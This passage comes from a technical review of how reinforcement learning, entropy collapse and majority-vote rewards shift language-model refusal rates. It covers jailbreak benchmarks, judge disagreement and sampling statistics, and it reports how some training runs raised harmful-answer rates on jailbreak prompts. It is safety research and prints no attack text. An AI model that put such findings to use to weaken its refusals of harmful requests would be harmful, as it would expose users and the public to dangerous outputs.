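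*Clipping* limits how far training can push a token's probability before the model samples new responses. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, training stops reinforcing a token once its probability has grown by 20%. A token at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% can never reach it, because rising to 100% is growth of only 11%. The limit holds back unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. An opening such as "Sure" is unlikely on a prompt that the model nearly always refuses. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, raising the limit to 1.28 was enough to increase entropy during training.

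Clipping is not the root cause, though. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps, even with a single update per batch, where clipping has no effect. Jin and colleagues saw a milder fall with one update per batch, using the same model family and training data. The learning rate in the newer experiment was nearly three times as high, which may explain some of the difference.

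The variety of the training problems also matters. With 1,246 problems the final entropy was about 0.09, and with 616 it was below 0.03, whether the researchers chose the problems for similarity or at random. Accuracy barely fell in the run with 616 similar problems, so a developer who tracks only accuracy could miss the drop in entropy.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* connects these token-level effects to the model's overall behavior. Its local rule, based on whether an update favors tokens that are already likely, predicted the direction of the entropy change in 95.5% of the intervals between saved versions of the models. The paper also splits the total entropy of a response into parts. Applied to refusals, the split is

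total entropy = entropy of the decision + p × entropy among refusals + (1 − p) × entropy among answers

The decision to refuse or comply can contribute at most 1 bit of entropy. A 300-token answer contributes about 500 bits, at the entropy per token that the previous section took from Llama's harmful answers. A large change in how often the model refuses could therefore barely change the usual token-level average.

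### Prompts unlike the training data

Few mathematics training sets contain requests that a model would refuse, so whether entropy collapse affects refusals depends on how far it spreads beyond the kind of prompt used in training.

Jin and colleagues compared competition mathematics, which resembled their training data, with prompts that test whether a model follows formatting instructions. Entropy fell on both, but clearly less on the formatting prompts. Borderline requests are at least as far from mathematics as formatting instructions are, which is a reason to expect mathematics training to sharpen refusals only weakly. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers appear to have measured how uncertain the model was about the words of the prompts, not about its responses.

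Hao and colleagues report that entropy on the training data predicts entropy on unseen test sets well. However, their benchmarks cover only mathematics and coding, so the result gives little evidence about very different prompts.

Sampled responses from the experiments by Jin and colleagues provide more direct, if confusing, evidence. On the formatting instructions, the average success rate over 64 attempts rose from 22.7% to 30.2% after ordinary GRPO training on mathematics, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 64 attempts fell from 80.5% to 72.9%. So on some prompts, the model succeeded at least once in 64 attempts before training and never did afterwards. One would expect this if training had sharpened responses to prompts outside mathematics.

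But the share fell further, to 62.1%, in the run that used only tokens with zero or negative advantage, and that run ended with the highest entropy of any run. Entropy collapse therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Training on one subject can evidently remove rare behavior on another without lowering entropy, but the mathematics runs do not show whether refusals or answers would disappear.

### What a KL penalty changes

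A KL penalty should limit all of these effects. How it does so depends on how completely training solves the problem it sets.

Mroueh analyzes GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, a penalty of weight β and no clipping, and assumes that each round of training finds the exact optimum. Let s be the probability of success in the previous round. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the next round gives

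log-odds of success = log-odds in the reference model + 1 / (β√(s(1 − s)))

The last term is always positive, so if the process settles, the success rate ends up above that of the reference model. The process is a reward tilt that GRPO adjusts each round. If answering counts as success and β is 4, the answer rate settles at about 42% for a prompt that the reference model answers 30% of the time, and at about 3.7% for one that it answers 1% of the time, so refusals fall on both. If refusing counts as success, refusals rise by the same reasoning, even on prompts that the reference model leaned toward answering.

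Real training can stop far short of this fixed point. Mroueh trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with β = 0.1. At that weight, the formula adds at least 20 to the log-odds of success, which puts the success rate near 100% on practically every question the model ever solves. The model's actual average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh attributes the gap to errors in sampling and optimization.

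The same analysis shows that a third outcome does not always cause sharpening, because at the exact optimum, responses with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the reference model. In the example with malformed text, refusals and answers would end up at no more than 62.5% and 37.5%, their original five-to-three ratio, instead of drifting toward 90% refusals and beyond. Rad and colleagues similarly find that plain gradient steps favor the likelier of two equally rewarded outcomes, while steps with a KL penalty for moving away from the current model leave their ratio unchanged. Whether a third outcome leads to sharpening therefore depends on the penalty and on how training carries out the update.

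Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a weak penalty for departing from the original model is likely to cause collapse. When the reward is 0 or 1, a model that repeats one valid response scores as well as one that produces all valid responses in their original proportions. In theory, even a very weak penalty breaks the tie in favor of the original proportions. But a real model may be unable to represent those proportions exactly. A weak penalty then favors whichever approximation produces valid responses most often, even if it has lost nearly all variety. That approximation is likely to be one that repeats a single valid response, because this is easy to learn and almost never fails.

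He illustrates this with a toy model that writes three-symbol sequences using three possible symbols. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, which leaves nine valid sequences. The model chooses the last symbol without seeing the first, so it cannot reproduce the ideal distribution over the nine. With β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and with β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. Entropy was about 3.1 under a strong penalty and 0.04 under a very weak one, compared with about 2.0 for the ideal distribution. Other settings came much closer to the ideal but produced more invalid sequences.

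Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. If it carries over to refusals, training won't necessarily concentrate probability on whichever the model initially favored, refusing or answering. When a reward accepts both, a fixed apology is about the easiest valid response to repeat.

### Keeping entropy up

Developers can also control entropy directly. One method adds an entropy bonus whenever entropy falls below a target. Jin and colleagues used this to hold entropy near its starting level. Average accuracy on mathematics was slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO, at 45.4% against 45.0% for the run with four updates per batch. They also got good results by reducing the weight of tokens with positive advantages. *On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* instead rescales each batch so that updates that raise entropy balance those that lower it.

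These methods control an average over many tokens and prompts, so they do not fix the refusal rate on any particular request or remove a reward for answering. A strong entropy bonus can also lower a high refusal rate. Suppose refusing and answering earn the same reward, and training applies an entropy bonus of weight α to the decision and a KL penalty of weight β. The optimum raises the old probabilities to the power β/(α + β) and rescales them. Because this power is below 1, the distribution becomes flatter, the reverse of sharpening. With equal weights, a refusal rate of 99% would fall to 91%. Jin and colleagues used far smaller bonuses in their experiments, 0.001 and 0.002, and applied them to single tokens.

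Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs in the group, so that common outcomes no longer receive extra reinforcement. On a set of problems with many valid solutions, this increased the share of solutions the model found from 16% to 44% in one domain and from 32% to 90% in another. At the method's equilibrium, an outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, which suits a search for varied solutions. But if refusing and answering a request both score 1, the method would push the refusal rate toward 50%, even if the model previously refused that request 99% of the time.

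## How many refusals are borderline when the same prompt is sampled again

Sharpening has a visible effect only on prompts that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. Prompts that the starting model refuses 60% to 90% of the time allow the clearest comparison between the effects of sharpening and those of a reward for answering. Only a small minority of prompts in standard tests of harmful requests fall in that range.

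### Twenty responses to each harmful request

Larsen combined four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) with five random seeds to get 20 responses per prompt. The 876 prompts came from two public test sets and were direct requests without jailbreak wording. A second language model, the *judge*, labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. With a larger Llama model as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B's 20 responses did not all get the same label for 32% of the prompts. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku judging the same responses, the figure was 27.3%.

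A prompt counts in those percentages even if only one of its 20 responses is labeled differently from the rest. A stricter count includes a prompt only if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses share a label. The table gives both counts, along with the share of prompts that got more than one label in five responses at a single temperature. Claude 3.5 Haiku assigned all the labels in the table.

| Model | More than one label in 20 | Fewer than 16 of 20 agree | More than one label in 5, temperature 0 | More than one label in 5, temperature 1 |
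|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes are between a refusal and a partial answer. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of prompts got more than one label. That falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. The stricter count falls from 10.2% to about 5% either way. Of these figures, 5% is the closest to the share of prompts that are borderline, which is about 44 of the 876. A researcher would need around 2,000 harmful prompts of this kind to find 100 borderline ones for one model.

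Many of the borderline prompts involve little danger. On Llama 3.1 8B, 7.9% of prompts had a most common label that covered only 40% to 60% of responses, and most of these prompts asked for copyrighted text. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% failed the 16-of-20 test, while none of the 15 self-harm requests did. A study that takes its borderline prompts from these test sets may mostly measure how training changes refusals to reproduce song lyrics and book passages.

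The models lean toward complying with some of the prompts. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, the model complied fully at least once. The median number of attempts needed to get a full answer in those 454 was two, so in about half of them the model complied at least half of the time.

A fair comparison of a model before and after training uses the same temperature for both tests. If a developer tested at temperature 1 before training and at 0.3 afterwards, the lower temperature alone would make the model's behavior look more consistent, which would resemble sharpening. Larsen's 20 samples mix four temperatures, so the share of refusals among them does not estimate the refusal probability at any one temperature.

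### Judges that disagree

Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the 35,005 responses they both evaluated. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. In the most common disagreement, the Llama judge labeled 1,580 responses refusals and the Claude judge labeled them partial answers. For another 940 responses, the Llama judge's label was refusal and the Claude judge's was full compliance. When only responses on which the judges agreed are counted, the share of prompts whose responses received more than one label falls from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns that this drop doesn't measure judge error, because the filter also removes responses that really are ambiguous.

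A judge can also give identical text different labels. The Claude judge did so for 0.44% of pairs of identical responses from Llama and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5. If a judge mislabels a random 1% of responses, a prompt that the model refuses all twenty times still has an 18% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Real errors probably cluster on ambiguous responses, which would make the effect smaller for clear refusals. Even so, the share of prompts that change "at least once" is sensitive to labeling errors.

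One-sided errors are worse, because they can put a prompt on the wrong side of 50%. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used a classifier called WildGuard to measure how often their models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The average was 52.8%, but an audit of the classifier's labels lowered it to 27.8%. If all the errors were missed refusals, WildGuard caught about 65% of refusals, and a model that refuses a prompt 70% of the time would appear to answer it 54% of the time.

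Using the same judge before and after training doesn't make the two refusal rates fully comparable, because training can change how a model refuses as well as how often. If its refusals become longer and start to offer safe alternatives, a judge that misclassifies them as partial answers will count fewer refusals even when the refusal probability hasn't changed.

### Asking again after a refusal

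Chat models also refuse many requests that only look harmful. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tests whether people can persuade a model to accept a request by first asking for something bigger. Jordan needed requests that models refuse only some of the time, so he or she started with 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and sent each prompt once to six commercial models. When a model refused a prompt from outside the harmful group, Jordan sent it to that model four more times.

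Two judges from other companies labelled every reply, and a reply counted only if they agreed. A prompt was *movable* if at least three of its four replies counted and the counted replies included both a refusal and a non-refusal. The movable share of refused prompts was 15.0% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 1.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol.

The figure for GPT-5.6 sol depends almost entirely on how the counting rule treats disputed replies, and it ranges from 1.1% to 29.1% under other defensible rules. Under the most permissive rule, the movable share lies between 21.8% and 34.5% for every model. The judges disagree most about borderline responses, so a rule that ignores disputed replies tends to leave out the prompts the count is meant to find. Jordan treats the percentages as orders of magnitude and advises against using them to rank the models, which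 seems right.

The procedure also favors prompts that the model tends to refuse. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.3 has only a 30% chance of being refused on the first pass, and only refused prompts are sent again. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.9 gives four identical outcomes about two times in three, so the model usually appears to refuse it every time. These counts are therefore a poor guide to how many requests the models usually answer but sometimes refuse, which is the group that sharpening should shift to compliance.

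Anthropic runs a separate classifier that can stop a request to Claude Opus 5 before the model finishes a response. Of the 7,664 prompts, the classifier stopped 794 and the model itself refused another 790. Jordan counted the two groups separately. A user might see both as refusals, but reinforcement learning on the model would change only the model's own refusals.

### Greedy decoding is not fully repeatable

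At temperature zero, 5% to 12% of prompts got more than one label (first temperature column in the table above), although greedy decoding should in principle give the same response every time. Some of that is judge noise, but the responses also varied. Llama 3.1 8B produced the same text all five times for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, traced the same problem to how the software groups requests. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. The order depends on which requests the software processes together. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text then changes too. When the researchers repeated greedy runs of the same models on the same prompts,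 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed.

The flips went in both directions and nearly cancelled. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts changed by only 1 to 6 percentage points over four to eight repeats. So greedy runs give fairly steady overall refusal rates, but the list of prompts that changed is unreliable. If 3% of prompts flip between a greedy run before training and one after it, the training may have had no effect.

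### When the reasoning settles the outcome

When a chat model responds without a chain of thought, its internal state at the end of the prompt already contains most of the information about whether it will refuse. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a simple linear readout of the activations at the last prompt token predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal, in all seven models tested. Of 91 greedy refusals from Qwen2.5, 87 opened with the same few words. But at a temperature of 2, which is far above normal settings, 43% of sampled responses to prompts refused under greedy decoding diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening.

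Reasoning models can write hundreds of words before they refuse or comply. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, asked how much of the variation in their answers comes from that text. They took 1,946 prompts from five test sets and, for this experiment, added 500 borderline ones because some models refused most of the others. For each prompt, they sampled five chains of thought, then five final answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full, detailed compliance). They then compared the spread of all 25 scores with the spread among the five answers that shared a chain.

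Fixing the chain of thought cut the average standard deviation by about half in the two smallest imitations of DeepSeek-R1 tested, from 0.212 to 0.108 in the one built on Llama and from 0.230 to 0.118 in the one built on Qwen. Halving a standard deviation removes three quarters of the variance. The average standard deviation fell from 0.105 to 0.065 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, leaving almost no variation in the latter.

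Part of this drop would appear even if the chains had no influence, because five samples often miss a rare outcome. For a prompt that gets compliance 10% of the time regardless of the chain, the average measured standard deviation would be about 0.28 with 25 answers and 0.17 with five. The modest drop for Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chains matter. Results on individual prompts are stronger evidence. On one prompt given to gpt-oss-20b, two chains led to full compliance in all ten further answers, and the other three led to refusals in all ten. This split would almost never occur if each answer independently had a 40% chance of compliance.

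Yamaguchi and colleagues also looked for where in the chain of thought the outcome becomes fixed. They chose prompts on which answers varied widely between chains but hardly at all when sampled from the same chain. They then cut the chains off after each sentence and sampled ten continuations from each cut. The outcome was settled gradually in gpt-oss-20b, but the first sentence was often enough to settle it in the Llama-based model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

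For one harmful prompt, researchers started this model's reasoning with different opening sentences and sampled 15 continuations of each. With one opening, the average compliance score was 0.98. With another that meant nearly the same thing, the model refused all 15 times. Openings that described the request as something another person had asked usually led to refusals, while openings that began working on the task more often led to compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the Qwen-based model, which had learned from the same teacher.

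In a model like this, the refusal probability is the sum over all openings of each opening's probability times the refusal rate that follows it. Training can therefore change refusals just by changing which openings are common. Suppose three openings each have a probability of 20% and always lead to a refusal, while a fourth has a probability of 40% and always leads to compliance. The model refuses 60% of the time. Sharpening the choice of opening with an exponent of 2 gives a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 to refusing and 0.4² = 0.16 to complying. Because sharpening favors the most common opening, the refusal probability falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16) ≈ 43%, even though most responses were refusals before.

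It is unclear how many models behave this way. The finding comes from selected prompts, and the imitation models learned their reasoning by copying DeepSeek-R1's text, without reinforcement learning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that copying may produce reasoning that looks like deliberation but doesn't serve the same function. The two models they compared also differ in size, so the comparison could not isolate the cause.

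### Estimating a refusal probability

The standard error of an estimated refusal probability is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the refusal probability and n is the number of independent samples. The table applies this formula to prompts with different refusal rates. Each row also applies to a prompt that the model answers, rather than refuses, at the stated rate.

| True refusal probability | Standard error, 20 samples | Standard error, 100 samples | Chance that 4 samples all agree | Chance that 20 samples all agree |
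|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.2 points | 5.0 points | 12.5% | about 0% |
| 70% | 10.2 points | 4.6 points | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 6.7 points | 3.0 points | 66% | 12% |
| 95% | 4.9 points | 2.2 points | 81% | 36% |
| 99% | 2.2 points | 1.0 point | 96% | 82% |

Comparing a prompt's refusal rate before and after training involves two estimates, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 times that of a single estimate. For a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 16 percentage points with 20 samples each time and 7 points with 100. With 20 samples each time, a single prompt's refusal rate would have to change by more than 30 points for the difference to be convincing.

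Detecting rare outcomes takes even more samples. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses per prompt at each temperature and found safety failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature zero, with higher rates at higher temperatures. If a prompt has a 5.5% failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures is 84% with three samples and below 1% with 100.

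For an average over many prompts, adding prompts usually helps more than adding samples. Weak sharpening, with an exponent of 1.2, would raise a refusal probability of 70% to about 73%. That change is too small to detect on one prompt, but with 100 such prompts and 20 samples of each before and after training, the standard error of the average change is about 1.4 points. Jordan found the same pattern when measuring how an earlier request changes compliance. With 60 prompts, going from one to ten responses per prompt narrowed the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 points. With ten responses per prompt, going from 10 to 60 prompts narrowed it from 19.4 to 8.7 points.

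### Why selected prompts drift back

Borderline prompts are scarce, so researchers have to search for them, and the search distorts the first measurement. For example, a test set might contain 800 prompts that a model refuses 95% of the time and 200 that it refuses 50% of the time. If a researcher samples each prompt four times and keeps those with mixed results, about 175 of the 200 borderline prompts pass, but so do about 148 of the other 800, because the model happened to comply with them at least once.

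In the samples used for the selection, the model refuses the chosen prompts 61% of the time, but their true average refusal rate is 71%. If the researcher trains the model and samples again, refusals will appear to rise by ten percentage points because of *regression to the mean*, even if the training had no effect. This rise could be mistaken for sharpening, which also increases refusals on prompts that lean toward refusing.

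In Jordan's data, the movable prompts had a compliance rate of 42.3% in the samples used to select them and 23.1% in fresh samples, with no training in between. Stricter scoring of the fresh samples, which counted disputed and partial replies as non-compliant, may explain some of the fall.

Chang and colleagues avoided the problem when they compared models on the 10% of prompts that one model answered most often. They used half of that model's responses to choose the prompts and the other half to score it. Taking more samples when choosing prompts also helps, because a prompt with a 95% refusal probability seldom looks like a 50/50 prompt across twenty samples.

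### A second training run

Drawing new samples accounts for chance in the measurement, but chance also affects training. The examples come in a random order, and in reinforcement learning the model learns from randomly sampled responses. A researcher can estimate how much this matters by training the same starting model again with a different random seed.

Chang and colleagues measured such differences at an earlier stage of training. They built 150 models with one billion parameters each, using 25 pretraining data mixtures, three pretraining runs per mixture and two separate rounds of safety training per run, with the same safety data in a different order. Each model then gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. After correction for sampling noise, the rates of non-refusal on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run, and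 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data.

If these rates have a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, two models typically differ by about 5 points on a prompt when their correlation is 0.984, and by about 18 points when it is 0.811. A control run therefore has to start from the same model, since a separately pretrained one is a poor substitute even with the same data and safety training.

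Judging by the variances that Chang and colleagues report, changing only the order of the safety-training examples also shifts a model's average non-refusal rate by roughly 2 points. Adding prompts or samples would not reduce this shift, which is larger than the 1.4-point sampling error for the hypothetical set of 100 prompts. A 3-point rise in refusals after a single training run could therefore be due to the random seed. These figures come from small models that had instruction tuning and preference training but no reinforcement learning, so they are only a guide. Results may well vary more with reinforcement learning, because early random responses affect what the model samples later.

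A second training run also helps distinguish sharpening from random drift. If a prompt that starts at 70% refusals drifts to 0% or 100% by chance, two independent runs would end at the same extreme only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If training sharpens the decision, both runs should move nearly every such prompt toward refusal.

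## Training a model to agree with its own majority answer

Sharpening should be easiest to find when a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The model should become more likely to decline requests it already mostly declines, and more likely to answer those it mostly answers. In the closest published test on refusals, Khattar and colleagues trained five small chat models with this reward on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful requests. The results matched the prediction for harmful requests that the models mostly declined. Only three results covered requests that the models mostly answered, and one of them clearly contradicts the prediction.

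### How a vote becomes a reward

The method is called test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions it has to answer in the test. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, designed it for problems that come without an answer key. For each problem:

1. The model samples 64 responses.
2. A program, the *extractor*, takes a short final answer from each response. This is the response's *label*.
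3. The most common label counts as the correct answer, even if it has far less than half of the votes.
4. Of the 64 responses, 32 go into training. Each one gets a reward of 1 if its label matches the winning label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO updates the model.

Training a model to agree with its own majority answer can work surprisingly well. One 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 12.9% to 40.2% on a hard competition test. At the start of training, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total, so even when the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers differed from it and correctly earned no reward.

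Khattar and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. To competition problems from the AMC set, they added 60% as many harmful prompts, apparently about 50 harmful prompts to 83 problems. Training ran for 250 steps with eight prompts per step, so each prompt came up about 15 times. They used no KL penalty.

The harmful prompts in each run were jailbreak attempts from one of three datasets. The third, Llama Artifacts, contains attacks tuned against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After training, the researchers tested each model on other prompts from the same dataset and used a safety classifier to identify harmful responses. The table gives the harmful-answer rate, in percent, before and after training.

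| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

### The two halves of the prediction

In 12 of the 15 cases, the starting model gave harmful answers less than half the time. The rate fell in 11 of these and stayed at 1% in the other. The average over the 12 cases fell from 17.6% to 3.4%. This agrees with the first half of the prediction, but a general push toward refusing would have had the same effect.

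The three cases that started above half could distinguish between the two, but their results were mixed. In one, the rate rose from 82% to 94%, as the second half of the prediction implies. It barely changed in another, from 90% to 88%, and fell from 74% to zero in the third. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, which covered only two of the models, Khattar and colleagues called the effect on the harmful side weak.

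Even the 12-point rise is less certain than it looks, because the paper gives different starting rates for the same untrained models in two tables, one for these runs and one for runs on mathematics alone. Llama 1B starts at 6% on WildJailbreak in one table and 20% in the other, and at 18% and 0% on Llama Artifacts. The paper does not explain the differences, and the tables have no margins of error. A change of two points therefore means very little, but the falls from 41% to 3% and from 74% to zero are too large to dismiss for these reasons.

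A reply can also be harmless without being a refusal. Models this small sometimes answer a jailbreak attempt with nonsense or miss the point of the request, and the classifier can count those replies as safe. Some of the fall in harmful answers could therefore come from a decline in the quality of the responses, which did get worse in other ways.

### Why refusals win the vote

Khattar and colleagues found that the effect was much stronger on the safe side, and they attribute this to the extractor. A mathematics problem has a final answer, but a response to a harmful request usually doesn't, so the extractor used the last token of the response as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways and so get the same label, whereas harmful answers end in many different ways, which splits their votes among many labels.

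Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 74% of the time. Of 64 responses, about 47 are harmful answers and 17 are refusals. If the refusals all share a label, it is the most common one unless at least 17 of the answers also share a label. Each refusal then gets an advantage of about +1.69 and each answer gets −0.59, so training pushes the model toward refusing even though it mostly answered. The tipping point is where the share of refusals equals the share of the most common answer label, rather than at 50%, and it could be as low as a few percent if the answers have many different labels.

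This could explain how a rate of 74% falls to zero, but it doesn't easily explain why the other two high rates didn't also fall. At a harmful-answer rate of 82%, 11 or 12 of the 64 responses would still be refusals, and at 90% about six would be. That would often be enough for refusals to win the vote if the other answers were scattered. Perhaps these two models' answers had more similar endings, or perhaps many prompts produced no refusals, so the vote had none to reinforce. Khattar and colleagues offer an explanation for the general pattern but don't examine the 74% case separately.

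They also don't report how often refusals shared a label. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of 91 Qwen refusals opened with the same words, but this is only indirect evidence that refusals share a label, because the vote depends on how a response ends. Newer models' refusals are more varied, so they would probably share a label less often.

### Changing the extractor

If the extractor matters this much, changing it should change the results. Khattar and colleagues tried two changes.

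In the first, any response without a number got the same empty label. In preliminary runs with Qwen 1.5B, harmful answers fell further, and the drop grew as the share of jailbreak prompts in training rose. However, this pattern was not consistent across models and datasets.

It is not obvious why this change should favor refusals, since a refusal and a harmful answer without numbers now count as agreeing. If all 64 responses have the empty label, training doesn't push the model in either direction. The change may favor refusals because they hardly ever contain numbers, while harmful answers often contain quantities or numbered steps. Harmful answers with numbers would get non-empty labels, lose the vote and become less likely.

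The second change was a filter that gave no reward when the winning label wasn't a number. With this filter, training Qwen 0.5B on the mixture with JailbreakV-28k prompts no longer reduced harmful answers or mathematics accuracy. Because the harmful prompts were still in the training data, this is the paper's best evidence that the votes on them caused those effects. The evidence covers only one model and one dataset, and the filter fails against prompts that an attacker writes to get around it.

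A refusal experiment could avoid much of this trouble by having a classifier label each response "refused" or "answered" and counting all answers together in the vote. He et al. argue that voting suits mathematics because the answers have a clear format, and that many other tasks have no good rule for deciding which responses agree.

### Training without harmful prompts

Khattar and colleagues also trained the models on mathematics alone, and on mathematics mixed with 50 ordinary instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. The table again shows harmful-answer rates in percent. The mixed runs were tested only on JailbreakV-28k.

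| Model | Mathematics alone, JailbreakV-28k | Mathematics alone, WildJailbreak | Mathematics alone, Llama Artifacts | With ordinary instructions, JailbreakV-28k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 27 → 24 | 40 → 34 | 70 → 67 | 27 → 38 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22 → 21 | 36 → 38 | 76 → 77 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama 1B | 9 → 7 | 20 → 19 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama 3B | 5 → 4 | 35 → 5 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama 8B | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 90 → 92 | 1 → 3 |

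Training on mathematics alone changed the rate by six percentage points or less in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception is Llama 3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%. The paper notes this case but doesn't explain it. In the main results, the same model's rate fell only to 16% when its training included WildJailbreak prompts, so that fall can't be counted as an effect of voting on harmful prompts. In the other ten cases where the rate started below 50% and fell, it fell further with harmful prompts in training than without them.

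Training on the ordinary instructions raised the harmful-answer rate in all five models, by between 2 and 16 points. Before training, all five gave harmful answers to these test prompts less than 30% of the time, so sharpening on each prompt would have lowered the rate. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the reward strengthened instruction-following in general, and that this carried over to harmful requests. On this account, the models' most common behavior on the training prompts, following instructions, spread to prompts they had mostly refused.

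That is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the explanation based on labels. Helpful answers to ordinary instructions presumably end in as many ways as harmful answers do, so their votes should scatter too. Those groups would also contain almost no refusals for the reward to penalize. The vote would mostly be between different answers, and it isn't clear how that makes a model more willing to comply with a jailbreak.

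### Lower accuracy in mathematics

Including harmful prompts also made the training less effective at improving mathematical accuracy. For the comparison, Khattar and colleagues ran the mixed training for 350 steps instead of 250, so that the model trained on about as much mathematics as it did without the harmful prompts. The table gives accuracy on AMC, in percent.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics alone | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts |
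|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| Llama 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

In all 15 cases, accuracy was 1.5 to 14 points lower than after training on mathematics alone. The Qwen models still improved on their starting accuracy, but the Llama models fell below theirs in eight of nine cases.

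The likely cause of the failure is visible in the training logs, where Llama 8B began many solutions with nearly the same words whatever the problem was. Llama 1B, trained with WildJailbreak prompts, often wrote that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to entropy collapse. Majority voting is especially prone to this collapse because a model that ends every response with 0 always agrees with itself and earns the full reward. A stock apology earns the reward in the same way. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder form of the problem in mathematics, where voting keeps a model stuck on a popular wrong answer.

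Firmer refusals don't seem to require this loss of accuracy. Adding ordinary instructions also lowered every model's accuracy, by up to 14.6 points for Llama 3B, and those runs made the models less safe. When Shen and colleagues rewarded low entropy on 15,000 safety prompts, with a KL penalty, Llama 3.1 8B became much harder to jailbreak, and its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 49.0% to 51.2%. Their training contained no mathematics, however, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

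### Single prompts behind the averages

Khattar and colleagues report averages over datasets, so a harmful-answer rate of 36% could mean that the model answers every prompt 36% of the time, or that it always answers 36% of the prompts and never answers the rest. Sharpening would lower the average in the first case but not change it in the second.

Some of the falls in harmful answers are probably too large to come only from sharpening the model's decision on each prompt. On WildJailbreak, Qwen 1.5B's rate of harmful answers fell from 36% to 2%. If training had only sharpened decisions, any prompt that started with a harmful-answer rate above one half would have stayed above one half, so at most 4% of the prompts could have started there. At least 32 of the original 36 points would then have to come from prompts that started below one half. Those prompts would have to make up at least 64%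 of the test set, even if all of them were almost evenly balanced. In Larsen's tests with plain harmful requests, only about 5% of prompts were borderline. Jailbreak wording may well make models less consistent, but probably not to this extent.

Many prompts therefore probably went from mostly answered to mostly declined, which sharpening on single prompts can't cause. The test prompts also weren't in the training data, so training included no majority votes on them. Any change in the model's responses to them came from updates on other prompts.

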